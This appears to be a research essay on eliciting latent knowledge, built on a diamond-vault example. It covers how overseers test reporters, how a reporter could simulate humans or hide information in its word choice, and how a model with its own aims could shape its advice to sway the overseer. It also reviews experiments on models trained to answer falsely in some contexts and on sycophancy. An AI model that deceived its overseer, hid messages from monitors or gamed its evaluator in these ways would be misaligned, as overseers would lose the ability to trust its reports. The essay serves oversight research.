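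The overseer may not need many true labels if they can get them for the most informative cases. A few visits to the vault after unexpected warnings would expose the random reporter. If the reporter never gives such a warning, the overseer has to check cases that look normal, and would need about 270 random visits for a 95% chance of finding even one faked image. These numbers also assume that tampering can't fool the visitor, and that future tampering will resemble what the visits uncover.

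Dominance could also help an overseer decide whether a model they trust can replace one they don't. Suppose a trusted older model learns only what the footage shows, while a newer model's internal state separates all three cases. On the cases without tampering, the older model can imitate the newer one perfectly, so the estimated deficiency is zero, but across all three cases the deficiency is 0.5. An overseer who tested the models only on the cases without tampering, where the labels are correct, would conclude that the older model could fully replace the newer one, even though it misses every hidden theft.

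The overseer can do part of this test without labels by running both models on the same inputs and trying to compute the newer model's internal state from the older one's. If this worked on every input, the older model would be at least as informative as the newer one about every fact. But a method that works on 99% of inputs may fail on exactly the 1% with tampering, and the overseer couldn't tell whether the failures mattered without knowing which inputs involved tampering.

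Christiano and colleagues consider getting better labels by having a trusted person secretly operate the vault and try to fool other viewers. The operator knows what really happened, so a reporter that simulates the viewers will get some of the labels wrong. But a reporter could instead reason as well as possible using only concepts people understand, and it would get the staged cases right but fail when the AI system exploited something no person understands.

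Another idea is to use assumptions about which events should be related instead of labels. Suppose that a plan with some harmless-looking feature has a 49% chance of leading to tampering and a 1% chance of protecting the diamond, and that the two are independent. About half of the resulting footage then shows a safe diamond. People who don't understand the feature think that tampering and successful protection are equally unlikely, so a human simulator reports tampering for about half of this footage and successful protection for the other half. Across all cases, it reports each about 25% of the time and almost never reports both. Independent events with those frequencies would coincide about 6% of the time. This negative correlation suggests that the reporter is inferring what happened from the footage. But if training penalizes the correlation, a human simulator may learn to adjust its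 answers until they look consistent.

Several contest entries suggested rewarding a reporter if its answers help a second AI, for instance by helping it guess the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center objected that the reporter could hide information in its choice of words. In Blackwell's terms, such training makes the answers more informative to the second AI's decoder, but the overseer decodes them differently, by reading them as ordinary English.

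### When the model has aims of its own

So far, the predictor has had no stake in the overseer's decision. A model with its own aims might choose its answers to influence that decision, and the overseer may then be better off with a less informed model. In an example of our own, the overseer has to decide whether to open the vault, and the three states are equally likely. Leaving the vault closed gives both the overseer and the model a payoff of 0.

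| State of the world | Overseer's gain from opening | Model's gain from opening |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond gone | 2 | 1 |
| Diamond present, no guard | -3 | 1 |
| Diamond present, guard on duty | -1 | -3 |

A model that knows the state gets a higher payoff if the overseer opens the vault in the first two cases, so it gives the same advice in both. Following that advice would cause the overseer to lose 0.5 on average, so the overseer ignores it and keeps the vault closed, and both get 0.

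Now suppose the model knows only whether the diamond is gone. If the diamond is present, the model would lose 1 on average from opening the vault, so it recommends opening only after a theft. The overseer can safely follow this advice. On average, the overseer gains 2/3 and the model gains 1/3. The second model's information is a garbling of the first's, yet both the overseer and the model do better with it.

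Economists call costless messages that nobody can verify *cheap talk*. *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (Arieli, 2024) shows that garbling a fully informed sender's information can improve the outcome for both sender and receiver. For decisions with two actions, the paper also gives efficient algorithms for finding the best amount of information to give the sender.

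Giving the sender more information is safe when the sender's preferences over the receiver's actions don't depend on the state. Whitmeyer (2023), in *A More Informed Sender Benefits the Receiver When the Sender Has Transparent Motives*, shows that better information for such a sender never lowers the receiver's payoff in either the best or the worst equilibrium. A model that only wanted the overseer to approve its plan, whatever the facts, would fit this description. The model in the table doesn't, because it wants the vault open in some states and closed in others.

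Investigating first is not always safe for the overseer either. According to *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020), initial information can leave the receiver strictly worse off unless the game meets certain conditions.

Information can also do harm without any messages. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) describes a game in which one player guesses the colour of a card aloud and then a second player guesses. If they guess the same colour, each gets $2. Otherwise, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither knows the colour, the second player picks the opposite colour and each expects $3. When both know it, both guess correctly and get $2 each.

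In zero-sum games, where one player gains exactly what the other loses, better information never hurts the player who receives it, so it never helps the opponent. A theorem by Pęski, which Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extend to continuous signals, gives the exact condition for a change in information to favour one player in every such game. If the players' signals are independent given the state, that player's new signal must dominate their old one, and the opponent's old signal must dominate the opponent's new one. An overseer in a zero-sum game with a model should therefore want the model to know less.

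Sources that are equivalent for a single decision maker can also differ in games. In an example from *Comparison of Oracles* (Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang, 2025), two banks must each choose one of two days to renew their funding. One day is better, but the banks earn less if they choose the same day. Two public sources would be equally useful to either bank deciding alone, but only one of the sources can make an announcement that sometimes lets the first bank work out the better day when the second cannot.

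When both banks know the better day, each expects a profit of $10 million. When only the first knows it, the first expects $17.5 million and the second $4.5 million. Under the same payoffs, if neither knew, they could choose different days and expect $12 million each, so the first bank's knowledge is bad for the second.

These results concern the reports a model selects for the overseer. If the overseer instead reads the internal states with their own decoder and the model can't adapt to this, the overseer faces an ordinary decision problem and dominance keeps its usual meaning. If the model can learn to change its internal states in response, the overseer faces a game again.

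### Experiments

Researchers can test elicitation methods on models trained to give false answers in certain contexts. In an early example, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) trained models to answer truthfully when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and untruthfully when "Bob" does. It then trained probes on internal states from easy questions with "Alice" and applied them to hard questions with "Bob".

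The training data had the same ambiguity as the vault. A probe trained on the "Alice" questions could learn either to find the correct answer or to predict the model's output, and these differ only on the "Bob" questions. The probes recovered the truth on the "Bob" questions to a significant extent, and training on only easy questions made them slightly less accurate on hard ones. So a probe can learn to find the correct answer even when its training labels are also consistent with predicting the model's output. But the researchers created the false answers themselves, and a model's representation of the truth might be harder to find if the falsehoods had arisen in some other way.

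In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) have since built test models that keep knowledge their overseer lacks. That knowledge is harder to elicit from these models.

A different approach is to tell the model how reliable its evaluator is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026), Harris, Corra and colleagues add a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. When they use the model, they describe a better evaluator than any described in training. They hope the model will learn how its answers should depend on the evaluator, and use its latent knowledge to work out what an ideal evaluator would want.

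In their first experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on politically slanted answers. Each prompt named one of four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. At test time, they changed the label to "UNBIASED". The model's answers to paired questions from opposite political sides were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after the same training without labels. Random labels gave 49.4%, so adding text to the prompt didn't help by itself.

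The method undid only part of the damage, since the original model scored 82.0% when given the same request to be unbiased. An AI model judged the answers, and a closely related model had written the training data, so Harris and colleagues treat the numbers as evidence only of the effect's direction.

The second experiment is closer to ELK. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. When the user was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing. In training, s varied from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt described the evaluator to match. At test time, the prompt described a strict evaluator with s = 0. The rate at which the model wrongly agreed with the user fell to 21.6%, compared with 47.9% without labels, and its accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. The results varied a lot, and three of the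 nine training runs failed to overcome the original model's tendency to agree.

This test was easier than the vault because correcting the user already earned a higher reward than agreeing whenever s was below 1. The model had therefore seen evaluators who rewarded the truth, and only had to extend that pattern to a stricter one. In the vault, no evaluator rewards a correct answer about a faked image. People can also check one-digit sums, so the experiment can't show whether the method would elicit something its overseer doesn't know.
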